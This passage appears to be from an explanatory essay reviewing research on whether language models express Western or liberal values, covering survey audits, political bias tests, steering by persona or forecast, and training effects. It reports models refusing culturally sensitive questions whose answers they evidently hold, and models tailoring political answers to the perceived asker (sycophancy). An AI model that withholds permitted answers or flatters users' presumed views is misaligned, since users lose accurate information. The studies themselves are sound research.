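Most of this work draws on the World Values Survey, whose latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022. One block of 19 questions asks whether an action such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers ask the model each question many times, tell it to reply only with a number, and average the replies. The 19 averages form a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in 19-dimensional space. Each human respondent's answers form one too. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

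Three questions are enough to show the arithmetic. The ratings here are invented:

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Beating children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Respondent A | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Respondent B | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Each row averages 5. Subtracting that average leaves (4, 0, −4) for the model, (2, 1, −3) for A and (0, −3, 3) for B. To get the cosine, one multiplies the entries pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

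- Model and A: (8 + 0 + 12) / (√32 × √14) ≈ 0.94
- Model and B: (0 + 0 − 12) / (√32 × √18) = −0.5

Subtracting the average matters a lot. On the raw ratings the model's similarity to B would be 0.63, which looks like rough agreement and comes mostly from the fact that all the ratings are positive numbers. (Researchers usually also divide by the spread of each person's ratings, but this doesn't change the angle.)

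The subtraction removes information about how strict a person is overall. Someone who answered 6, 5 and 1 would get exactly A's score, despite being one point stricter about everything. The measure therefore captures only which things people condemn more than others. This is a real limitation for studying religion, because a lax believer and a strict one may rank sins in the same order.

### Twenty models from two countries

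Most of the early evidence for a Western lean came from American models, so it couldn't show whether the lean was specific to American companies' models or common to language models in general. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The Chinese government requires Chinese developers to embed socialist values in their models.

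Each model answered the 19 questions on what can be justified and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The researchers asked everything in English and in Chinese. They told the model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality, and ran each combination 20 times. They compared the results with World Values Survey answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people, and with moral questionnaire answers from about 500 people from each country.

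On both questionnaires, the models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, a model's cosine similarity to a Chinese respondent was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American one. This gap was slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American models (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.18, and the maker's country had no detectable effect on it when the prompt did not mention nationality. The World Values Survey comparison leaves out five models that refused some of its questions, such as the one on abortion.

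Matching the prompt's language or persona to a respondent's nationality made the model's answers slightly more similar to that respondent's. Each change raised similarity by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey, and each effect was below 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. A Chinese model that was prompted in Chinese and told it was Chinese was still closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese respondents.

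Haslett and colleagues then removed groups of questions to find out which ones produced the gap. On the moral questionnaire, it was the statements about care, which Americans and models both rated above all the others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex, and to a lesser extent abortion and divorce, easier to justify than the Chinese respondents did. They found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits harder to justify. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models.

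Liberal and conservative interpreters of scripture argue about much of that list, so a lean of this kind could plausibly affect which readings a model chooses. The question on benefits shows that the lean isn't purely liberal, since disapproval of benefit fraud isn't usually considered a progressive cause.

The comparison covers only two countries, so "more American" means nearer to Americans than to Chinese people. The models might have been nearer still to Swedes or Canadians. In 2024, Tao and colleagues had already placed several GPT models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The countries are also less uniform than the labels suggest. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The models' tilt toward Americans was much larger, but this result is a reason to doubt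 that the Chinese average is representative of Chinese morality.

A later test with smaller models also found that they had no advantage in matching respondents from their own country. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model against survey data from the three countries, using 63 personas defined by country, sex, age and education. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst of all on Chinese respondents. It had about a third as many parameters as the other two, so lower general ability may explain some of its poor performance.

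### Advice about parents, marriage and work

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate casual sex from 1 to 10, but they do ask what to do about their families. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten dilemmas of this sort, each ending with "What should I do?", and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents gets a job offer abroad.

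The imagined users came from ten countries. Some wrote in English and some in their own language, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a World Values Survey figure for each country from the scores to see whether the advice was more individualist than people in that country.

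On average, the models' advice was less traditional than local opinion, by 0.76 points. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. By topic, it was largest for advice on women's careers and arranged marriage. For Japan, the advice was more traditional than local opinion, with a gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models advise Japanese people as members of the hierarchical, group-minded Japan of older English-language writing, while Japanese people today are fairly secular and relaxed about divorce. If that is right, a model can also err by treating a society as more traditional than it is, an error that does not involve importing liberal values.

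The national figures look unreliable. The audit uses Q45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in this wave of the survey the divorce question is Q185, as the list in Haslett and colleagues' paper confirms. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, groups Q45 with questions about duty and obedience. It puts the items that the audit uses for women's careers and for deference at work under trust in institutions, and the audit's "obedience" item under gender equality. The audit thus seems to have compared advice about arranged marriage with opinions about authority in general.

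It is also odd that several countries score exactly 1 or 5 on an item. The audit explains these scores as national averages at the end of the answer scale, but that could happen only if every respondent in the country had given the same extreme answer. The figures seem more likely to rank countries against each other, in which case subtracting them from a judge's score doesn't mean much.

The Japanese result is affected most, because Japan scores the maximum of 5 on both the supposed divorce item and the religion item. Adding the gap back to Japan's national figure gives about 3.6 for the advice itself, which is still on the individualist side of the midpoint and higher than the roughly 2.9 for India. The models may well hold an outdated picture of Japan, but the audit doesn't establish that they do.

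Some findings do not depend on the national figures. One of the two judges rated the answers' emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 and on family at about 2.8. All three models tended to advise caution when the dilemma concerned a manager's bad decision, so they were more willing to side with the individual against a parent than against a boss. The effect of language differed by model. For users who named the same country, Claude gave more collectivist advice in the local language than in English, Gemini gave more individualist advice, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. But the judges were themselves language models, agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and may share any bias they were meant to detect.

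### Political lean

Far more researchers have studied models' politics than their family advice. Rozado's tests in 2024 put most conversational models left of centre, and later audits have mostly agreed. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that these audits frequently find a left-liberal tilt, whose size depends on the topic, the wording and the model. The Washington Post published its own test in June 2026. ChatGPT presented positions associated with the left in 80% of its answers, according to Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026), an Israeli news report on that test. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, describes six of the chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, as handling political questions very differently from one another.

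*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results from the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz, given to eight open models in 14 languages and 300 configurations that varied the framing, instructions, answer format and order of the options. Most models landed on the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted their scores considerably. The quiz's scoring also pushes meaningless replies towards the centre, so a model that gives such replies can look moderate.

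A more basic problem is that a model may adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three standard political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the asker's stated identity. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that the usual audits partly measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A political questionnaire sent with no introduction probably looks like it comes from an academic, and the left-leaning score partly reflects the model's adjustment to that audience. In their view, no single political position describes a model, because its responses vary with who is asking.

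The same thing happens on a small scale with real users. In the days before the American midterm elections of 2026, Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 people ask ChatGPT identical questions from their own accounts, first with its memory of earlier conversations on and then with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never recommended a vote (in 2 of 576 answers), and its sources and tone hardly changed. The answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised. An answer about prayer can tilt in the same way while citing only real jurists, so a progressive Muslim and a conservative one who both have memory on might get different impressions of what their law permits.

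The laboratories' own published measurements look considerably better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test using about 500 prompts written from liberal, neutral and conservative standpoints, some deliberately inflammatory. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as one-sided coverage or political opinions stated as the model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal prompts produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses shows signs of political bias, though most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

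Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests that ask for the same help from opposite political sides. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), an AI grader checked whether a model's responses to each of 1,350 such pairs were equal in depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, but other AI graders gave broadly similar results. Anthropic's model evaluations still included a test of political even-handedness in June 2026.

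These scores are compatible with the audits because they measure something different. A paired test measures how well a model argues for a position it is given. A model could write equally good essays for and against woman-led prayer and still present the same side every time a user asks what Islam teaches. Both companies also tested mainly on American politics, where the two sides are Democrats and Republicans, so neither test would detect a model that treated Sunni and Shia law unequally.

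### Telling a model whom to speak for

So far, the models have mostly answered without being asked to speak for anyone else. The complaint about imported values is about cases where a user does ask this, and the obvious defence is that a competent model would then drop its default values.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested this with countries. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. Besides a version with no mention of a country, they tried three framings. The user could say "I am from Jordan", tell the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or ask how someone from Jordan would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' default answers began between 0.31 and 0.37 away from the national distribution of opinion. The table shows how much closer each framing brought them on average, with negative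 numbers for framings that made things worse:

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 it removed about a fifth of the distance. The distance somewhat overstates the models' error, because each gave only one answer per question, and one answer can't match a divided country. If Jordanians split evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from them.

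The models also changed their answers by much more than they gained in accuracy. GPT-5.4's forecasts differed from its default answers by 0.261 on average but were only 0.073 closer to local opinion. Claude's differed by 0.209 and were 0.019 closer. The rest of the change overshot local opinion or moved away from it. Qwen's forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from local opinion than its default answers.

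The gains were greatest on religion. All four models correctly gave God more importance when answering for people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco than for people in Britain. They did much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and underestimated how much Chinese people trust theirs. Local models had no advantage either. When asked to forecast Arab opinion, Jais, a small model built for Arabic, moved away from it, while all four general models moved towards it.

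Someone who wants a religious answer can tell a model to "speak for Sunni law", which gives it a persona, or ask "what would most Sunni jurists say?", which asks for a forecast. Wedgwood and colleagues studied countries, not schools of law, but their results suggest that the forecast will usually be more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with what most people say, so a perfect forecast on woman-led prayer would report the prohibition, and an answer giving Abu Thawr's dissenting view would count as an error.

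Knowing that Egyptians are devout is also different from knowing what devout people think about a disputed question. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the latter, using Pew Research Center surveys of religion in 12 Asian countries and territories. It compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people who chose it. The score is 100% when the two distributions match and falls as the model's probability moves further along the answer scale from people's actual responses. On a question with four ordered options, a model that was always one step off would score 67%.

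GPT-4o Mini scored 95.2% on the non-religious questions and 90.2% on the religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently misrepresent religious views, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. On two other measures of distance, GPT-4o Mini's answers were about as close to public opinion on religious questions as on the rest, and Gemini's were slightly closer. In the breakdown by subject, GPT-4o Mini scored lower on demographics (88.8%) than on religion. Questions counted as religious only if they contained the word "religion" or "religious", which would miss questions about prayer or karma that used neither word. Both models are also old by now.

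Prompting in the local language brought smaller open models closer to public opinion on one of these measures, but not on another. The clearest case was Google's Gemma 3 for Sri Lanka, where switching from English to Sinhala cut the divergence from 0.47 to 0.32. Llama 3.2 was far from public opinion in Taiwan in either language. Starting the prompt with a statement of citizenship also brought models closer to public opinion.

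Shankar and colleagues found a more troubling pattern with a test built for India, which asks whether a flattering or an unflattering scenario about members of a religious community is more plausible. GPT-4o Mini favoured the unflattering scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the flattering ones for Hindus, Sikhs and Sufis. Many Sufis are Sunnis, so the different results for those two groups must come from the words used to name them.

 

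Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025) that a model told to answer as a member of a group tends to portray the group as outsiders see it and to leave out the differences among its members. A believer who asks a model to speak for their tradition may therefore get an outsider's picture of believers.

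Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models to answer survey questions as accountants, nurses, dancers and members of some 230 other occupations. They placed the answers on a map that runs from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Nearly all of them stayed in a broadly Western region. Occupations in religion and theology moved towards the traditional side but landed nearest the English-speaking countries, not the African-Islamic ones, so the models seem to default to a Western cleric when the prompt names no faith.

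Steering can therefore fail in two ways. The model may keep its default values and add some local vocabulary, or it may replace them with a caricature. On woman-led prayer, the first failure is to recommend Abu Thawr's view because it suits the model's default, and the second is to state the prohibition as though no jurist had ever questioned it. The caricature is harder to catch because it is what many outsiders expect a Muslim to say. An average can also hide both failures, since a model whose answers are too liberal on marriage and too pious on everything else may come out close to the national mean.

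Further training does not necessarily solve this. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model on the five personas it had represented worst. All five improved, with a 16.8% reduction in bias, but the retraining moved the bias rather than removing it. The model's worst cases were American before the retraining and elderly Chinese people afterwards.

### Objections to the questionnaires

The simplest objection is that a model forced to pick a number may not be expressing any values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, GPT-4 chose the option in a particular position up to 92% of the time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers moved closer to random choice after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues, by contrast, report that cultural differences get stronger when models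 may answer freely. Perhaps the most damaging result comes from the STONIC benchmark, which compared the values models expressed in a questionnaire with those in their free-text responses to situations. The median correlation within a model was 0.04, which is practically zero.

Didenko and colleagues tested what stays the same under such changes. They gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices, and varied the topic and the role the model played. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second randomness setting. The scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. One can therefore say with some confidence that one model is more secular than another, but how secular either of them is depends on how one asks. Judging whether a model imports values requires knowing how secular it is more than how it ranks against other models.

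In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with unstable answers by sending 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They compared the spread of answers with the answers of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Individual answers swung with small changes in wording, but around a stable centre. For most models this centre was further from the nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other.

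This complicates the word "Western", because the models Haslett and colleagues studied could be nearer to Americans than to Chinese people and still resemble no actual population. Zhang and colleagues describe the centre as idealised, which fits a product that companies train to be agreeable. Some of the distance from human populations could also come from the way models use rating scales, so it would be rash to conclude that they have a morality unknown to humanity.

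For religious questions, the most serious objection is that national populations don't match religious traditions. Sunni law has followers in Indonesia, Egypt and Michigan, and most Sri Lankans are Buddhists, so a Sri Lankan average is a poor guide to the views of Sri Lankan Muslims. Zhang and colleagues found that even national profiles are mixtures of the same five types of people in different proportions. Pew does ask about religion, but its surveys record what adherents think, which may not be what their authorities teach. Surveys also don't show which positions the tradition's best arguments support.

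### From a general lean to a particular reading

Even if the lean is real and fairly large, as the evidence on marriage and sex suggests, it doesn't show that a particular reformist reading was imported. Suppose an impartial expert would give the reformist reading on 5 of 20 disputed questions, and a model gives it on those 5 and 3 more. The lean may explain the extra 3. But a user who sees only one of the 8 answers can't tell whether the expert would have given it too, and for 5 of the 8 the expert would have.

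Agreement with Americans is also weak evidence that a model borrowed its values from them. The lean on the moral questionnaire came from the care items, and a model that stresses compassion when it speaks for Theravada Buddhism agrees with American survey respondents but also with much of the Pali canon. None of these surveys varies the tradition's arguments, so they can't show whether a model would read the tradition differently if the other side had a better argument.

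A survey that found no liberal or Western bias in a model's answers would not show that the model reasons from inside a tradition either. A model that matched Egyptian opinion exactly might still choose among jurists by their popularity in Egypt, which a jurist would consider no better than choosing by their popularity in California.

Readers can use the surveys to see where to be careful. The gaps are widest on sex, marriage and the discipline of children, and the models' advice puts personal autonomy well ahead of family. A permissive answer about divorce therefore deserves more scrutiny than one about fasting while travelling.

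## How training produces the lean

Surveys can show that a model's answers about divorce resemble Americans' answers, but not why. The developer may have intended the resemblance, or the text and sample answers used to build the model may have already leaned that way. To find out, researchers examine the data available for training, test models at successive stages of training, and compare models whose developers had different aims.

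### The text a model starts from

Much of the text available for pretraining is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Common Crawl, whose copies of the web supply many training collections, acknowledges that English takes up too much of its data, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help. Neither source gives the share of English in a particular model's training text, which also depends on how many pages each website has and how developers filter them.

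English text about Islam isn't all liberal. A Salafi organisation in Toronto, writing in English, produced one of the sharper attacks on woman-led prayer. The skew probably comes more from what people find worth writing about. Journalists covered a single Friday prayer that Amina Wadud led in Manhattan because it was new, while an imam who teaches the ordinary rule against it every year seldom publishes anything. A model's training data will therefore contain a lot about Wadud and rather little about why most Muslims never considered the question open.

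Only a small part of classical Islamic law exists in English translation. To learn the rest, a model needs digitised Arabic text, and the people who digitised it had their own preferences. KITAB's *Bias in the OpenITI corpus* traces the sources of a large research collection of Arabic works. In 2021, about 45% of the collection's texts came from al-Maktaba al-Shamila ("the comprehensive library"), a free program that an Egyptian programmer known only as Nafi' started around 2003 for his own use. By 2020, al-Shamila held between 7,000 and 8,000 texts.

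Shamela's background is conservative and Sunni. Its website once told users not to publish anything through the program that strayed from Sunni teaching, and to load books by "the people of innovations" only to refute them. Four authors had their own sections, all heroes of the Salafi movement, including the medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya. In 2012 a Saudi missionary office began sponsoring it, and KITAB reports that the data-entry staff then grew from five to thirty. Zaydi and Ibadi Muslims, whose books the main collection lacked, made their own versions. The three largest sources of the research collection also left out Arabic writing by non-Muslims, according to KITAB's *Diversifying the OpenITI corpus, One Text at a Time*.

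KITAB describes tools for historians, so none of this shows that an AI company trained on Shamela. But the texts are free to download, which gives any developer who wants classical Arabic in bulk an obvious reason to use them. If developers did, the Arabic part of pretraining would tilt towards strict hadith scholarship. Abu Thawr's opinion would still appear, though largely in books by jurists who rejected it. So the available text may well skew in opposite directions in the two languages, and "Western training data" describes only one of them.

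### Sample answers and preferences

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model on sample questions and answers. Then, in *preference training*, they use comparisons between answers to push the model towards the better ones.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both steps, at intervals asking each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The sample answers had a large, early effect. When a Llama model was trained on the WildChat collection, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise came in the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was trained on a different collection, Alpaca, it hardly became more neutral,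 but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model known for noncommittal answers. A model trained on them picks up some of OpenAI's caution, perhaps without its developer deciding that it should be cautious about immigration. This makes a developer's choices harder to distinguish from the effects of training data, because the data may contain an earlier developer's choices.

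Preference training changed the models' stances less, though one method still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the standard data, in which the better and worse answers usually express similar values. When they built pairs of answers that did differ in values, preference training could change the models' stances considerably.

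Training on a lopsided set of sample answers can also produce a model that is more lopsided than the set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, divided by party, education or religion, disagree. They mixed the two majorities' answers in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100% of one group's, and trained three base models on each mixture. On questions that the training data covered, the models gave the better-represented group's answer more often than the data did. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the trained model agreed with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group.

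The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues used the model's full probabilities, so it was not just an artefact of always taking the likeliest answer, which would turn a 70% majority into unanimity. It mostly disappeared when the model reasoned before answering, although the model still leaned in the direction of its training data. On questions outside that data, the models leaned the same way but less strongly.

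The same experiments show that such a lean can be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed it whatever the model's starting point, but a common form of preference training did not. The preference training left a strongly partisan model close to where it began unless the new data favoured the other side. The lean also passed to smaller models trained on the first model's output, even on tasks that did not call for an opinion.

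These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact amounts won't carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the mechanism is still worrying. A company could hire people to write sample answers about religion, somewhat more than half of whom prefer inclusive interpretations, and unintentionally end up with a model that favors those interpretations most of the time.

### Knowing local opinion and declining to state it

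Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and refusals are common on topics where many believers and Western liberals disagree. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that refuses a culturally sensitive question lacks the answer or is withholding it. The researchers put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models. The models had to answer for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and the researchers compared the results with 1.53 million survey responses. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because Western safety training commonly targets their topics, which include homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

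Their accuracy score depends on how far the model's answer is from the national average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − national average| / length of the scale

Suppose people in a country average 2 on a question that runs from 1 to 10, and the model answers 5. It is 3 points off on a scale 9 points long, so it scores 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67.

A refusal contains no answer to score, so Zahraei and colleagues scored the average of the permitted answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one as it began to refuse. On the sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718 and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690, which means the withheld answers were closer to local opinion. The gap is small, about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but 19 of the 23 models with post-training showed it.

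The researchers distinguish *suppression*, where the model encodes local opinion fairly well but declines to state it, from *representational bias*, where it answers but gets local opinion wrong. They assign 11 of the 29 sensitive questions to suppression and 9 to representational bias, and find no serious problem with the other 9.

In one example of suppression, a model told to imagine being Libyan refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality is. When asked how an average Libyan would respond, it answered 1 out of 10, close to the survey average of 1.1. Rewording questions this way reduced suppression across the models, which fits the earlier finding that models are usually more accurate when asked to predict a group's answers than when asked to answer as a member of it. The rewording did not reduce representational bias, which appeared mostly on questions about gender equality. Zahraei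 and colleagues expect that only training data from the region would help with that bias.

Zahraei and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.58 for models' answers on both LGBTQ+ questions and gender equality, although they describe the first as reasonably accurate and the second as bad. The topics differed more clearly in refusals, which averaged 42% on LGBTQ+ questions and 22% on gender equality. The accuracy score also measures the size of an error but not its direction. A model that portrays Egyptians as too conservative loses as much as one that portrays them as too liberal, so the errors on gender equality aren't necessarily egalitarian.

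Refusals became more common as training went on in OLMo 3, an open model whose developer released versions from each stage. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The accuracy of the answers it did give was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667 at those stages, so the later training made the model answer less often without making its answers less accurate. The researchers could also make models refuse more or less often by intervening directly on refusals, which supports the view that a refusal need not mean the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

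The pretrained OLMo model had scored only 0.477, so post-training as a whole brought its answers closer to opinion in the region. This is awkward for the theory that raw data is neutral and developers then make the model Western. (A pretrained model is also bad at following instructions, which probably explains some of its low score.)

The problem persisted in a model built for the region and when questions were asked in Arabic. ALLaM-7B, a Saudi model built for Arabic, refused sensitive questions more often than benign ones by 37.6 percentage points, the largest gap among the models. When asked in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English, though the surveys show real differences among those countries. Accuracy on sensitive questions was lowest for Algeria, at 0.53, and highest for Palestine, at 0.73,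 even though Palestine also had the highest refusal rate, at 35%.

GPT-5 did much better. It refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones. When asked how an average person in the country would answer the sensitive questions, it scored 0.756, the highest accuracy in the study. A model can therefore be accurate and still refuse few questions. GPT-5 is itself no longer recent, and the refusal rates of the study's older open models are probably a poor guide to what most users now encounter.

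The evidence for suppression has limits. When the researchers widened the sensitive set from 29 questions to 222, using three language models to judge sensitivity, the gap in average accuracy disappeared, although the withheld answers still matched the spread of human opinion somewhat better. Reversing the labels on the answer options changed one model's score on a question by 0.147 on average, about five times the main gap, so the method can't show what a model encodes about any single question. Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals did contain an answer, but leaving out the doubtful cases made the effect stronger.

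Of the two failures, representational bias comes closer to importing values, because the model confidently gives an answer in a community's name that the community would not give. It is also the failure that Zahraei and colleagues mostly found on questions about women. A model that suppresses what it has learned about Sunni law might instead tell the user that it can't comment on women and prayer. That would impose an outside view of which subjects are too risky to discuss, but it wouldn't impose a reading of the law.

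### Political figures and private morals

If developers' preferences explained everything, Chinese models would express Chinese values, and in one respect they do. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models simply to tell the user about each of 3,991 political figures, in as many of six languages as each model supported. In a separate conversation, the same model then judged how favourable its description had been.

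Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes more than xAI's Grok did. These findings come from a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* and reported by Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

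This can be true alongside Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models, like American ones, answer value surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people, because Buyl and colleagues compared models with each other, while Haslett and colleagues compared them with people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans rate the justifiability of divorce at 8 out of 10 and Chinese people rate it at 4, while American models rate it at 8.5 and Chinese models at 7.5. The Chinese models would be more conservative than the American ones, but both would be closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

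The subjects differ as well. A Chinese company has legal and commercial reasons to care how its model describes a Hong Kong activist. It has much less reason to check how the model rates casual sex, so on that subject the model may keep the attitudes it learned from its training data. The task may matter too, since describing a politician in prose and rating divorce with a number can elicit different values. The starkest contrast in Buyl and colleagues' study changes both the company and the language, so it can't separate their effects.

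Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came closer by testing seven models before and after post-training. They wrote 79 short descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down another's aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. Their main results use the 31 disputes on which models answered most consistently.

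Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After post-training, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour, but it was the only model to end up strongly favouring China. The others finished near neutral or leaning against China. With only seven models, six shifts in the expected direction could be luck (p = 0.125), although a test that took the size of the shifts into account gave stronger evidence of a real effect (p = 0.032).

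Bladon and Bent's study is decent evidence that post-training can give a model a national preference, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. They accept that a pretrained model may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal, and they tested loyalty to countries, not views on marriage. Post-training also uses data, some of it written by other models.

### What developers write down

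Some developers publish the behaviour they want from their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in words that the view's supporters would recognise. It can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing the teaching. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

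The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar aim. On political, cultural and religious questions where values differ, OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant viewpoints and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Users can generally ask for a perspective from anywhere on the spectrum. OpenAI makes an exception for clear ethical wrongs, where a broad consensus exists and the model should say so.

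Neither company tells its models to prefer liberal interpretations of scripture. A model that followed either company's document on woman-led prayer would probably report the rule of the four schools and mention the early dissent. But the documents leave open whether "acceptance" means acceptance among Sunni jurists, among Muslims or among everyone who has written on the subject. Abu Thawr's view would get a sentence under the first standard and perhaps half the answer under the last. A model also needs a standard for what counts as a clear ethical wrong, and people who agree about slavery may disagree about whether excluding women from a role in worship is one.

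Anthropic lists values for Claude to weigh when requests raise conflicts, including autonomy, equality and religious freedom, but also communities and traditions. A liberal would be comfortable with nearly all of them. A traditionalist might add that reticence is itself a liberal habit, because a liberal state also treats what God requires as a question on which reasonable people differ. The traditionalist has a point, but a company whose customers include Sunnis, Catholics and atheists can't take one tradition's side on such questions without betraying the others. Most believers would presumably prefer a reticent company to one that preached a rival faith.

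Training may also fail to achieve the aims set out in written principles. A model can learn to avoid announcing opinions and still choose which jurists to mention based on preferences it acquired from sample answers.

### Consulting religious groups

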